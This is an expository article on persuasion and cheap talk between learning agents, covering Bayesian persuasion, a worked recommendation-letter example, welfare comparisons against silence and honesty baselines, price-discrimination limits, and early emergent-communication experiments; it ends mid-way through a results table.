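# Learned signalling between agents with different interests: can a self-interested sender persuade without lowering total payoff?

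## The two agents, the message and the payoffs

Learned signalling is a part of multi-agent reinforcement learning in which one program, the sender, learns what to tell another, the receiver, which learns how to respond. The sender sees the state of the world that matters to both programs but cannot act on it. The receiver sees little or none of that state, but after getting the signal it takes the action that determines both payoffs. If the two payoffs always move together, the programs only have to find a shared code. If they don't, the sender can sometimes earn more by distorting its signal, so the receiver has reason to trust it less.

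*Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ride-sharing platform. The platform knows where the riders are, but its freelance drivers decide where to drive. The platform influences them by choosing what information to show them. If it shares nothing, they miss profitable trips.

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained senders and receivers of this kind and plotted the sum of the two payoffs beside the sender's own. They presented the curves as an attempt to show that a self-interested and "somewhat deceptive" sender does not harm social welfare and might raise it in some scenarios. Social welfare here means the equally weighted sum of the sender's and receiver's expected payoffs, with nobody else counted. Changes in welfare can be measured against a silence baseline, where the receiver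 acts on its prior knowledge alone, or an honesty baseline, where the sender always reveals the state. A sender can raise welfare above the silence baseline and still leave it below the honesty baseline, so a claim that welfare rose needs to specify the baseline.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward. Its policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes each action in each state. Its return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, and the goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a three-cell corridor. A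 step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, and there are no rewards after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return $V$ from the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.9\times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976.

With a neural network for a policy, and no description of the environment to start from, one cannot just solve such equations. Policy-gradient methods let the agent act and then nudge the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

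$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which action $a$ does better than the policy's own average from state $s$. Actions that beat the average become more likely, and actions that fall below it become less so.

All this assumes that the environment stays fixed, which isn't true when the other agent is also learning. Suppose a recruiter has learned that students with a recommendation are usually good. If the professor starts recommending more freely, the recruiter should respond differently to the same letter, although nothing about the students or the recruiter has changed. Treating the other agent as part of the environment is exact while that agent's policy is frozen, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, but fails when both agents are learning at once.

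How much the second learner matters also depends on how its payoffs relate to the first one's. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, Dughmi's survey of the computational theory, considers a sender that can bind itself to a reporting rule. If the two payoffs are always equal, the sender's best rule reveals everything, and if they always sum to zero, its best rule reveals nothing. In mixed-motive situations, which lie between these extremes, interests partly agree and partly conflict, so the sender usually benefits from revealing some information and withholding some.

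### A professor, a recruiter and a letter

The standard small example is a recommendation letter. Dughmi adapted it from an earlier story about a prosecutor and a judge, and Lin and colleagues later used it as a training task. A professor writes to a recruiter about each of many graduating students, and the recruiter decides whether to hire each one. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak. Both the professor and the recruiter know these proportions, but only the professor knows whether a given student is strong. Their interests conflict only over weak students. The professor gets 1 for every hire, while the recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring.

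In general notation, the state $s$ comes from a prior distribution $\mu(s)$ that both agents know. The sender's signalling scheme $\varphi(\sigma\mid s)$ gives the probability of each signal $\sigma$ in each state, and the receiver's policy $\pi(a\mid\sigma)$ gives the probability of each action after each signal. Write $r^i(s,a)$ for the sender's payoff and $r^j(s,a)$ for the receiver's. Either agent's expected payoff is

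$$\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_\sigma \varphi(\sigma\mid s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid\sigma)\, r(s,a),$$

with $r^i$ or $r^j$ in place of $r$. The signal does not appear inside $r$. Sending it costs nothing and earns nothing, so the sender can gain only by changing what the receiver believes and hence what it does. Nor does a signal carry a meaning of its own. If the professor wrote "blue" about every strong student and "green" about every weak one, a recruiter who knew the habit would read the letters perfectly well.

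### Talk without a promise

Suppose the professor may write whatever he likes on the day. Economists call this cheap talk: signalling that is free, that the receiver cannot check, and that does not bind the sender to any rule. The founding analysis is by Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of rules from which neither side gains by departing alone, in a setting where the state is a number on a scale. In every equilibrium the sender cuts the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. (The original proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

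Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action higher than the state by a bias $b = 0.1$. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual action and the one it wants. Exact reporting can't last, because if the receiver believed the reports, the sender would add 0.1 to each one. But a coarser scheme can last, such as one where the sender reveals only whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two actions, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower action and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to misreport.

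The bias determines the maximum number of intervals, $N$, which is the largest integer with $2bN(N-1)<1$. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this allows three intervals for a bias of 0.05, two for 0.1 and one for 0.25 or more. With only one interval, the message conveys no information. A wider channel does not raise the maximum, because the limit comes from the payoffs. Sobel and Crawford also showed that, under further assumptions and with both sides settling on the finest partition available, the receiver's expected payoff rises as the two agents' preferences become more similar.

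Cheap talk also has a babbling equilibrium, however closely the agents' interests align. The sender's signals are unrelated to the state, so the receiver does best to ignore them. The sender would then get the same payoff even if it told the truth, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The receiver acts on its prior, so payoffs are the same as in the silence baseline.

### Talk with a promise

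In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender chooses its signalling scheme before it learns the state, the receiver sees which scheme it chose, and the signal is then generated according to that scheme. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for itself. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from partly the same group as the 2023 experiments, divides this commitment into three steps: the sender settles on a scheme in advance, tells the receiver truthfully what it is, and keeps to it after learning the state. Without these steps, the game is cheap talk.

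When the scheme is public, it determines what each signal means, so the agents avoid the babbling trap. The receiver faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty and is not fooled. In the original example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible from a judge who starts out 30 percent sure of guilt. The prosecutor's best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the investigation was designed to maximize convictions.

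The most contested part of the model is whether a sender can bind itself in this way. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to cases where law or procedure binds the sender: disclosure duties on prosecutors, a school's fixed grading policy, and the registration of clinical trials before the first patient enrols. For automated senders, Dughmi adds that an operator can publish the scheme's source code and that receivers can audit the signals statistically over time. He also cites the argument that a sender who plays for long enough will keep its word to protect its reputation. Lin and colleagues object in the 2023 paper that reputation works only if earlier receivers can warn later ones, since otherwise a sender can announce a respectable scheme and use an exploitative one. A professor writing a single letter seems closer to that situation than to a registered trial. The commitment case is still worth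 solving first, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other form of communication.

### The sender's problem as a linear program

A sender with commitment can choose any vocabulary of signals and any probabilities for sending them. It loses nothing by using only signals that name an action, and this restriction makes the problem smaller. The result is related to what economists call the revelation principle.

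Any signalling scheme, however elaborate, can be reduced to one that recommends actions the receiver is willing to follow, by merging the signals that lead to the same action. Suppose a professor has 300 students, 100 strong and 200 weak, and describes each to a recruiter with one of three stock phrases. He calls 50 of the strong students "outstanding" and the other 50 "good". He calls 40 of the weak students "good" and the other 160 "adequate". The recruiter hires all the "outstanding" students, since they are all strong, and all the "good" ones, since 50 out of 90 are strong, but none of the "adequate" ones. Now suppose the professor replaces "outstanding" and "good" with "hire", and "adequate" with "don't hire". The "hire" group contains 100 strong students and 40 weak ones, and the recruiter still wants to hire from it, because hiring was the better choice in each of the two groups that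 were merged. The same students get jobs, so both payoffs are unchanged.

Willingness to follow is the obedience constraint. Given a recommendation $a$, the receiver's belief in state $s$ is proportional to $\mu(s)\varphi(a\mid s)$, and under that belief no other action $a'$ may promise it more. Multiplying through by the total probability of the recommendation clears the denominator in Bayes' rule and leaves an expression linear in $\varphi$. The sender's whole problem, in the form that Dughmi gives it, is then

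$$\max_{\varphi}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\sum_a \varphi(a\mid s)\, r^i(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,\big[r^j(s,a)-r^j(s,a')\big]\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } a,a',$$

with $\varphi(a\mid s)\ge 0$ and $\sum_a\varphi(a\mid s)=1$ in every state. The receiver's payoff enters only through the constraints. The sender attends to it exactly as far as it must to have its advice taken.

Honesty, which means recommending the receiver's best action in each state, always satisfies the obedience constraints. So does silence, which is equivalent to always recommending the receiver's default action, the one it would take without advice. The sender's optimal scheme therefore gives it at least as high an expected payoff as either. The receiver is guaranteed at least its expected payoff under silence, but this may be far below what it would get under honesty. The guarantee holds because, if the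 receiver did better overall by always taking its default action, it would also do better by taking that action after at least one recommendation, which would violate the constraints.

### Solving the letter

With no letters, hiring a student at random gives the recruiter an expected payoff of $\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot(-1)=-\tfrac13$, and not hiring gives 0. The recruiter therefore hires nobody, and the payoffs (professor first, recruiter second) are (0, 0).

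If the letters honestly reveal each student's quality, the recruiter hires only the strong third. Each side gets 1 for each of these students, so the average payoffs per student are (1/3, 1/3).

**The professor's best scheme.** Let $x$ be the probability that the professor recommends a strong student and $y$ the probability that he recommends a weak one. If the recruiter follows the advice, the professor earns $\tfrac13x+\tfrac23y$ and the recruiter earns $\tfrac13x-\tfrac23y$. Obedience to "hire" requires

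$$\tfrac13x-\tfrac23y\ \ge\ 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad y\le \tfrac{x}{2}.$$

The recruiter obeys "don't hire" only if students without a recommendation are not worth hiring on average, which requires $\tfrac13(1-x)-\tfrac23(1-y)\le 0$, or $y\le\tfrac{1+x}{2}$. Any scheme that meets the condition for "hire" also meets this one. The professor's payoff rises in both $x$ and $y$, so he recommends every strong student ($x=1$) and half of the weak ones ($y=\tfrac12$, the highest value the "hire" condition allows). His payoff is $\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, and the recruiter's is $\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$.

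| Scheme | Whom the recruiter hires | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | every strong student | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Professor's best | every strong student and half of the weak | 2/3 | 0 |

The recruiter now hires 200 of the 300 students, of whom 100 are strong and 100 weak. Every student it turns down is weak, and each one it hires is equally likely to be strong or weak. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the recruiter were turning away a few strong students, the professor could recommend them too, which would get him more hires and make his recommendation more believable. If the recruiter strictly preferred to hire on a recommendation, the professor could recommend more weak students and still get them hired. He keeps adding weak students until the recruiter is exactly indifferent between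 hiring and rejecting a recommended student. Lin and colleagues describe the favourable letters for weak students as lies, though a recruiter who knows the scheme draws no false conclusion from them.

At $y=\tfrac12$ the recruiter would do equally well to ignore the letters, which matters more for learning agents than for theorists. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, which makes (2/3, 0) attainable. The 2023 paper instead uses $y=\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, so that the recruiter gets a small positive payoff from following the letters. The payoffs are then $\tfrac23-\tfrac23\varepsilon$ for the professor and $\tfrac23\varepsilon$ for the recruiter. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.66 and a little under 0.007. The payoffs approach (2/3, 0) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and at $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ the professor is fully honest.

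Without the professor's promise, the payoffs return to (0, 0). Once he knows whether a student is strong or weak, he will write whichever letter is most likely to get that student hired. In equilibrium, every letter he uses must therefore lead to the same chance of a job. But the recruiter's beliefs across those letters must average to one third, so after at least one of them it thinks the student is at most one-third likely to be strong, and it refuses. Every other letter must then fail too. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders like this one, whose preferences do not depend on the state. Its main observation is that such a sender can gain credibility by degrading the information that serves it. Here, no amount of degrading is enough, because there is only one job to give or refuse and the recruiter refuses by default. The professor's 2/3 therefore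 comes entirely from commitment.

With commitment, the professor does well and the recruiter is no worse off than without letters. Compared with honest letters, though, the professor gains by lowering the recruiter's payoff. What happens to the sum of the two payoffs, and would that change if a weak hire reduced the recruiter's payoff more, or if the professor cared less about placing people?

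## When persuasion raises or lowers the sum of payoffs

In the recommendation letter example, the payoffs sum to 2/3 under both honest letters and the professor's best scheme. The totals are equal only because the professor happens to gain exactly as much from a weak hire as the recruiter loses. With other numbers, the professor's best scheme can raise or lower the total.

The size of the change also depends on the benchmark. Besides silence and honesty, a third useful benchmark is the highest sum that any signalling scheme could produce while the receiver still chooses its own action. A committed, self-interested sender never pushes the sum below what silence would produce. It can leave the sum far below what honesty would produce, although in some situations honesty produces the lower sum.

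### The guarantee against silence

The receiver's half of the guarantee comes from adding up the obedience constraints. With $a_0$ as its default action, every recommendation $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,\big[r^j(s,a)-r^j(s,a_0)\big]\ \ge 0.$$

In each state the probabilities $\varphi(a\mid s)$ sum to 1, so adding these inequalities up over all recommendations leaves

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_a \varphi(a\mid s)\,r^j(s,a)\ \ge\ \sum_s \mu(s)\,r^j(s,a_0).$$

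The left side is the receiver's expected payoff from following the advice, and the right side is its payoff under silence. The sender also does at least as well as under silence, since it could have committed to silence. Neither payoff falls, so their sum can't fall.

The argument has four premises: the sender keeps to a scheme it has announced, the receiver takes the best action given its beliefs, those beliefs are correct, and nobody outside the pair gains or loses. The receiver's half of the argument doesn't need the first premise, commitment, because any receiver that correctly understands a sender's habits can ignore the signals whenever they are useless to it. In their 2025 bargaining paper, Lin and colleagues treat silence as the "disagreement point" of a negotiation, because the receiver can impose it on both sides by refusing to listen. The sender's half does need commitment, as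 an example below shows.

The guarantee can fail when the receiver has false beliefs about the sender's behaviour. Suppose the recruiter thinks the professor recommends just under half of the weak students, when he recommends them all. It hires everybody and earns $\tfrac13-\tfrac23=-\tfrac13$ per student, less than it would earn by ignoring the letters. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be a cause. Programs that are still learning can easily hold such false beliefs.

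The premise about outsiders is easy to overlook. The sum of two payoffs leaves out the students, who have more at stake in the letters than the professor does.

### The comparison with honesty

Suppose the professor gains $g$ from each hire, and the recruiter still gains 1 from each strong hire but loses $L > 1/2$ from each weak one. Hiring at random then gives the recruiter a negative expected payoff ($\tfrac13-\tfrac23L<0$), so without letters the recruiter hires nobody. With honest letters, the expected payoffs are $g/3$ for the professor and $1/3$ for the recruiter.

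The professor's best scheme still recommends every strong student, and it recommends weak ones with the highest probability $y$ that the recruiter will tolerate. The recruiter follows a recommendation as long as $\tfrac13-\tfrac23Ly\ge 0$, which gives $y=1/(2L)$. Its payoff is then 0, and the professor's is $\tfrac{g}{3}\left(1+\tfrac1L\right)$. Relative to honesty, the sum changes by

$$\frac g3\left(1+\frac1L\right)-\frac{g+1}{3}=\frac{g-L}{3L}.$$

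The scheme adds $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{2L}=\tfrac1{3L}$ weak hires per student, and each one changes the pair's total payoff by $g-L$.

| $g$ | $L$ | Weak students recommended | Sum under silence | Sum under honesty | Sum under the professor's best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |

The professor's scheme produces a larger sum than silence in every row, as it must. Its sum can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum from honest letters, and it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the honest sum. With $L=1$ and $g=0.01$, honest letters produce a sum of about 0.337 and the professor's best scheme produces about 0.007, or 2 percent as much. He still prefers his own scheme because it doubles the number of students he places.

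Lin and colleagues' claim about their 2023 curves, that a selfish sender doesn't harm social welfare, therefore depends on what persuasion is compared with. Provided the premises hold, the obedience constraints guarantee that persuasion does no harm relative to silence, whatever the payoffs are. The claim has no general support when the comparison is with honesty, and the two tie in the letter example only because $g=L$. In an appendix on broader impacts, Lin and colleagues concede something close to this, writing that persuasion maximizes the sender's benefit, so its equilibrium "may not necessarily be advantageous for social welfare".

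A sender can also lower the sum relative to honesty without sending a single misleading message. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through the case of a lobbyist who decides how informative a study to commission for a politician. The politician wants the policy $a$ to equal the socially best one, $\omega$, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants $\alpha\omega+(1-\alpha)\omega^*$, a mixture of the socially best policy and a pet policy $\omega^*$ above 1. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and the one it wants. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the lobbyist's best study reveals everything. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, its best choice is no study at all. (The pet policy makes no difference, however extreme, because it costs the lobbyist the same amount whatever the study reveals.)

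Without a study, the politician chooses the average of $\omega$ and has an expected loss equal to its variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\omega)$. A fully revealing study removes this loss and changes the lobbyist's payoff by $(2\alpha-1)\mathrm{Var}(\omega)$, so the sum rises by $2\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega)$. If $\alpha=1/4$ and $\omega$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the study would raise the politician's payoff by 1/12 and lower the lobbyist's by 1/24. The lobbyist therefore commissions no study, and the sum is 1/24 lower than it would be with one.

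### When honesty lowers the sum

Honesty always gives the receiver its highest payoff, because the receiver then takes its best action in every state, but the sender may lose more than the receiver gains.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the receiver can guess the state or take a safe action. A correct guess gives each agent 1, and a wrong guess gives both 0. The safe action gives the sender 3 and the receiver 0.9 in either state. If the sender stays silent, a guess gives the receiver only 0.5 on average, so it takes the safe action and the payoffs sum to 3.9. If the sender reveals the state, the receiver guesses correctly and the sum drops to 2, because the receiver gains 0.1 while the sender loses 2.

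A sender that can commit would avoid this by committing to say nothing, but one that can't commit can get stuck telling the truth. Suppose the states are A and B, the sender has two messages with the same names, and the receiver believes them. In state A the sender gets 1 from sending "A" and 0 from sending "B", so it has no reason to lie, and the same is true in state B. Truth-telling is therefore a cheap-talk equilibrium, in which the sender gets 1 when silence would give it 3.

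Keeping quiet would help the sender only if the receiver treated silence as uninformative. If the receiver interprets an unexpected silence as "A", a sender that keeps quiet gains nothing in state A and loses 1 in state B. The game also has a babbling equilibrium, where the payoffs sum to 3.9, but the sender can't reach it alone once the receiver has learned to believe the messages.

Such cases also arise outside toy games. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) writes that a planner might raise everyone's welfare by releasing only part of what it knows about banks' solvency. He adds that a school may get its students better jobs by issuing coarse grades, and that noisy traffic reports can reduce congestion. All of these effects can occur when everyone is rational and understands how the reports are produced.

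### The highest sum attainable

The sender's linear program gives the highest sum that information alone can produce if $r^i+r^j$ replaces $r^i$ and the obedience constraints stay the same. Lin and colleagues point out that a sender in their model could adopt this sum as its own objective and would then "selfishly" optimize social welfare.

In the letter example with $g=2$ and $L=1$, the largest sum of payoffs that any letter can achieve is 4/3 per student, which the professor's own best scheme already achieves. Hiring everyone would raise the sum to 5/3, but the recruiter would lose 1/3 per student, so the professor could not persuade the recruiter to do this with any letter. When $g$ is below $L$, each weak hire lowers the sum, so honesty maximizes it.

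A selfish sender maximizes the sum of payoffs if some scheme reaches the highest attainable sum and leaves the receiver with exactly its silence payoff. The receiver never gets less than its silence payoff, so the sender can never get more than the highest sum minus that payoff. Such a scheme gives the sender this maximum, and any scheme the sender likes equally well must have the same sum. The letter with $g\ge L$ meets this condition, and so does the safe-action game. The letter with $g<L$ fails it because the sum-maximizing scheme is honesty, which gives the recruiter 1/3 more than silence does. The professor therefore lowers the sum to capture part of that 1/3.

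The total payoff under full information is sometimes a good stand-in for the maximum. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) studies schemes that tell a seller about a buyer's value for a good, and uses welfare under full information as its "gold standard". That makes sense here because a seller who knows the buyer's value can charge exactly that and never lose the sale. In the safe-action game, however, the total payoff is 2 under full information and almost double that under silence.

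Even computing the maximum can be difficult when there are several senders. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (2025) considers agents who each reveal information to a principal in the hope of being chosen. Maximizing their welfare is a non-convex problem even if none of them behaves strategically. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no efficient algorithm guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best value.

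### Equal totals and different winners

Economists have worked out the possible outcomes most completely for when the receiver is a seller who learns something about its customers and then sets a price.

Suppose six shoppers each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to make. Two value it at 1, two at 2 and two at 3. If the seller knows only these proportions, its best single price is 2. It sells four units and earns 8. The two shoppers who value the good at 3 each gain 1, and the two who value it at 1 don't buy. If the seller knows each shopper's value, it charges each shopper that amount and earns 12, and the shoppers gain nothing.

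Suppose somebody sorts the shoppers into two groups and tells the seller only which values each group contains. One group has the values 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the other has 2 and 3. In the larger group, prices of 1 and 2 both earn 4. If the seller chooses the lower price there and charges 2 in the smaller group, everyone buys. The seller earns 8, the same as with no information, and the shoppers gain 4 in total. Sorting the shoppers into 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 2 instead creates ties in both groups. If the seller settles them by charging 3 in the larger group and 2 in the smaller, it again earns 8, but half the shoppers don't buy and the rest gain nothing.

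| What the seller learns | Seller | Shoppers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Every shopper's value | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Groups 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Groups 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that the possible outcomes form a triangle on a graph of the two payoffs, and the last three rows are its corners. Any outcome is possible, with the right grouping of shoppers, if the seller earns at least its no-information profit, the shoppers don't lose, and the payoffs sum to no more than the total value of the goods. The theorem holds for any distribution of values.

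*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) identifies a mistake in one of the original paper's supporting propositions, which claimed that giving each group a single fixed price loses nothing. That claim can fail when two groups have identical make-up but face different prices, because the original definitions don't distinguish between those groups. The triangle result still holds, and even with one fixed price per group, part of the triangle is unattainable only when the seller would be indifferent between all the possible prices in the undivided market.

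In the last row of the table, the sum is lower than under silence, even though the seller is perfectly rational. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the shoppers neither chose the grouping nor received the information about it, and the proof assumes there are no such outsiders. An agent acting for the shoppers would have chosen the groups that give them a payoff of 4.

Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company with detailed data on its users. If it sells the data to producers, it has an incentive to sell as much as possible, which leads towards the second row. If it gives the data away to help consumers, it chooses the third row. Both policies produce a sum of 12 and differ only in who gets 4 of it.

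Competition between sellers can reduce the conflict between consumer surplus and total surplus. *On the Alignment of Consumer Surplus and Total Surplus Under Competitive Price Discrimination* studies producers who know their own costs and a consumer who knows how much they value each product. Under those conditions, the information that is best for the consumer also maximizes total surplus.

Some shoppers can also fare better than others. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) study a population of people of different types, each of whose welfare depends on what an outside observer, such as a seller or a lender, believes about them. They characterize every combination of payoffs across types that some information policy can produce. To find the efficient combinations, where no other policy would make every type better off, they solve an ordinary persuasion problem in which the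 sender is a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the types' payoffs. Each set of weights gives some of these combinations. Some policy makes every type strictly better off than revealing nothing would exactly when the planner gains from revealing something under every set of weights.

In one of their examples, an online marketplace can change which shoppers gain without changing the average gain. Forty percent of its shoppers are keen, meaning they tend to value a good highly, and 60 percent are lukewarm. The marketplace can tell the seller a shopper's type but not exactly how much the shopper values the good. If it reveals nothing, keen shoppers gain 0.6 each on average and lukewarm ones 0.2. If it reveals every type, the seller charges keen shoppers so much that they gain nothing, while lukewarm ones gain 0.6. The average over all shoppers is 0.36 in both cases.

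A partial policy does better than either silence or full disclosure. If the marketplace pools all the lukewarm shoppers with half of the keen ones, a low price in that pool earns the seller as much as any other would. At that price, keen shoppers gain 0.7 on average and lukewarm ones 0.6. Doval and Smolin leave the seller's profit out of welfare. When it is included, the partial policy still has the highest total per shopper, at 1.80, compared with 1.68 under full disclosure and 1.48 under silence.

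Sometimes information only redistributes payoffs. Doval and Smolin consider a lender that approves loans with a probability proportional to the applicant's expected chance of repaying. Whatever the lender learns, its beliefs must average to its prior, so its average approval rate stays the same. An information policy that gets one type of applicant more loans therefore takes the same number from the others.

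### What adding the payoffs assumes

Adding two payoffs assumes that they are on the same scale, and the agents' behaviour gives no evidence that they are. The professor recommends weak students with probability $1/(2L)$ whether a hire is worth a little or a lot to him, so his behaviour cannot reveal whether $g$ is above or below $L$, which determines the sign of the welfare change.

When the agents are programs, the sum of payoffs has a definite value because a designer writes down both reward functions. But whether persuasion raises or lowers that sum depends on the units the designer chooses. In the original recommendation letter example, persuasion and honesty give the same total payoff. Doubling the professor's reward changes none of the recommendations or hires, but it makes the total under persuasion 1/3 higher than under honesty.

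In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare their method with DIAL, a technique for cooperative agents in which feedback from the receiver trains the sender. They argue that adding a constant to all the sender's rewards would improve social welfare under their method but leave it unchanged under DIAL. This is wrong if welfare includes the sender's rewards, because the sender collects the constant regardless of how it learned to signal. The constant raises the sum of payoffs by the same amount under both methods and under silence. A bonus for each hire would favour the persuasive professor, who places twice as many students as an honest one, but such a bonus only makes $g$ larger.

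Weighting the two payoffs equally is a further choice. If a unit of the recruiter's payoff counts double, honest letters are worth $\tfrac13+\tfrac23=1$ and the professor's best scheme only 2/3, so persuasion lowers the total in the original letter example. The usual defence of equal weights is that the winner could compensate the loser. When $g$ is above $L$, the professor gains more than 1/3 by switching from honesty to his best scheme, so he could pay the recruiter the 1/3 it lost and still gain. But Kamenica and Gentzkow's model rules out such payments, and the 2023 game provides no way to make them. Adding payoffs is easier to defend when each agent plays both roles equally often, since its average payoff is then half the sum. That might be true of a population of interchangeable programs, but not of a ride-sharing platform and its drivers, whose roles are fixed.

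Even with the scale and the weights settled, the sum does not show how the payoffs are divided. In the original letter, where $g=L=1$, a weak hire adds nothing to the total, so the sum is 2/3 whenever the recruiter hires all the strong students. This holds when the professor is honest and the recruiter earns 1/3, when he uses his best scheme and the recruiter earns nothing, and when he breaks his promise by recommending everyone and the recruiter, who still trusts him, loses 1/3.

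## Learning to signal when the sender is not bound to a policy

The professor's letters and the recruiter's responses so far were calculated, but two programs that learn from reward have to find both by trial and error. At first the sender picks signals at random and the receiver acts more or less at random, and any shared code has to develop from there. The sender also makes no promise about how it will signal, so the two are playing a cheap-talk game.

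### How two learners end up babbling

Learners can end up babbling even when their interests agree completely. Suppose the professor now has the same payoffs as the recruiter, so both get 1 for a strong hire and −1 for a weak one. Honest letters would be best for both. The professor has two letters, A and B, and he starts by writing each half the time, whatever the student is like.

Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the probabilities that the recruiter hires after each letter. Raising $q_A$ changes the recruiter's expected payoff at the rate

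$$\tfrac13\varphi(A\mid\text{strong})-\tfrac23\varphi(A\mid\text{weak}),$$

which is $-\tfrac16$ at the start. The rate for $q_B$ is the same, so training pushes both hiring probabilities down. Meanwhile, writing A instead of B changes the professor's expected payoff by $q_A-q_B$ for a strong student and by the opposite amount for a weak one. If the two probabilities happen to differ, he has something to learn from, but the difference vanishes as both approach zero. Once the recruiter rejects everyone, every letter earns the professor the same, and he has no reason to make his letters informative.

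A slightly informative letter would not help them. Suppose the professor drifts into writing letter A for 60 percent of strong students and 40 percent of weak ones. A student with letter A is then strong with probability 3/7, up from 1/3, but the recruiter still does best to reject. The recruiter benefits from hiring on letter A only if a strong student is more than twice as likely as a weak one to get it.

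Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this trap for agents that share all their rewards. They point out that the trap can be stable in tasks where a receiver without messages has a single best policy, because the receiver should then ignore messages that are close to random, even if they carry a little information. Designers often add a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to keep agents exploring, but this makes the problem worse by pushing the sender back towards noise. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) attributes the difficulty to two general problems of multi-agent learning. Each agent must adapt to others that are also changing, and it is hard to tell which choice earned a reward.

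Eccles and colleagues found that agents often never used the channel, but those that started using it went on to find at least a locally optimal code. To get agents started, they added one training term that favours senders whose messages vary with the situation, and another that favours receivers whose actions vary with the message. If one agent attaches some meaning to the messages, the other has something to learn from. Most of the behaviour these terms favour is useless for the task, so agents still need the ordinary reward to learn which behaviour is useful.

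Conflict of interest creates a separate problem that encouraging agents to signal early in training can't always fix. In the original letter game, if the sender can't commit to a policy, no equilibrium gives either side a higher payoff than silence. Other mixed-motive games have informative equilibria, but learners may not find them.

### Early experiments with conflicting interests

The first results with deep reinforcement learning were discouraging. In *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each has its own private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and on each turn can send a string of symbols with no fixed meaning. Either agent can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If time runs out, both get nothing. Both agents send messages and act,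 unlike in a pure sender-receiver game.

Cao and colleagues could open or close two channels, one that showed the other agent's actual proposal and one that carried the free symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, the proposals still counted, but the other agent had to accept or refuse them without seeing them. The table gives the sum of the two rewards as a fraction of the highest possible sum.

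| Agents | No channel | Free symbols only | Proposals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sharing the total reward | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

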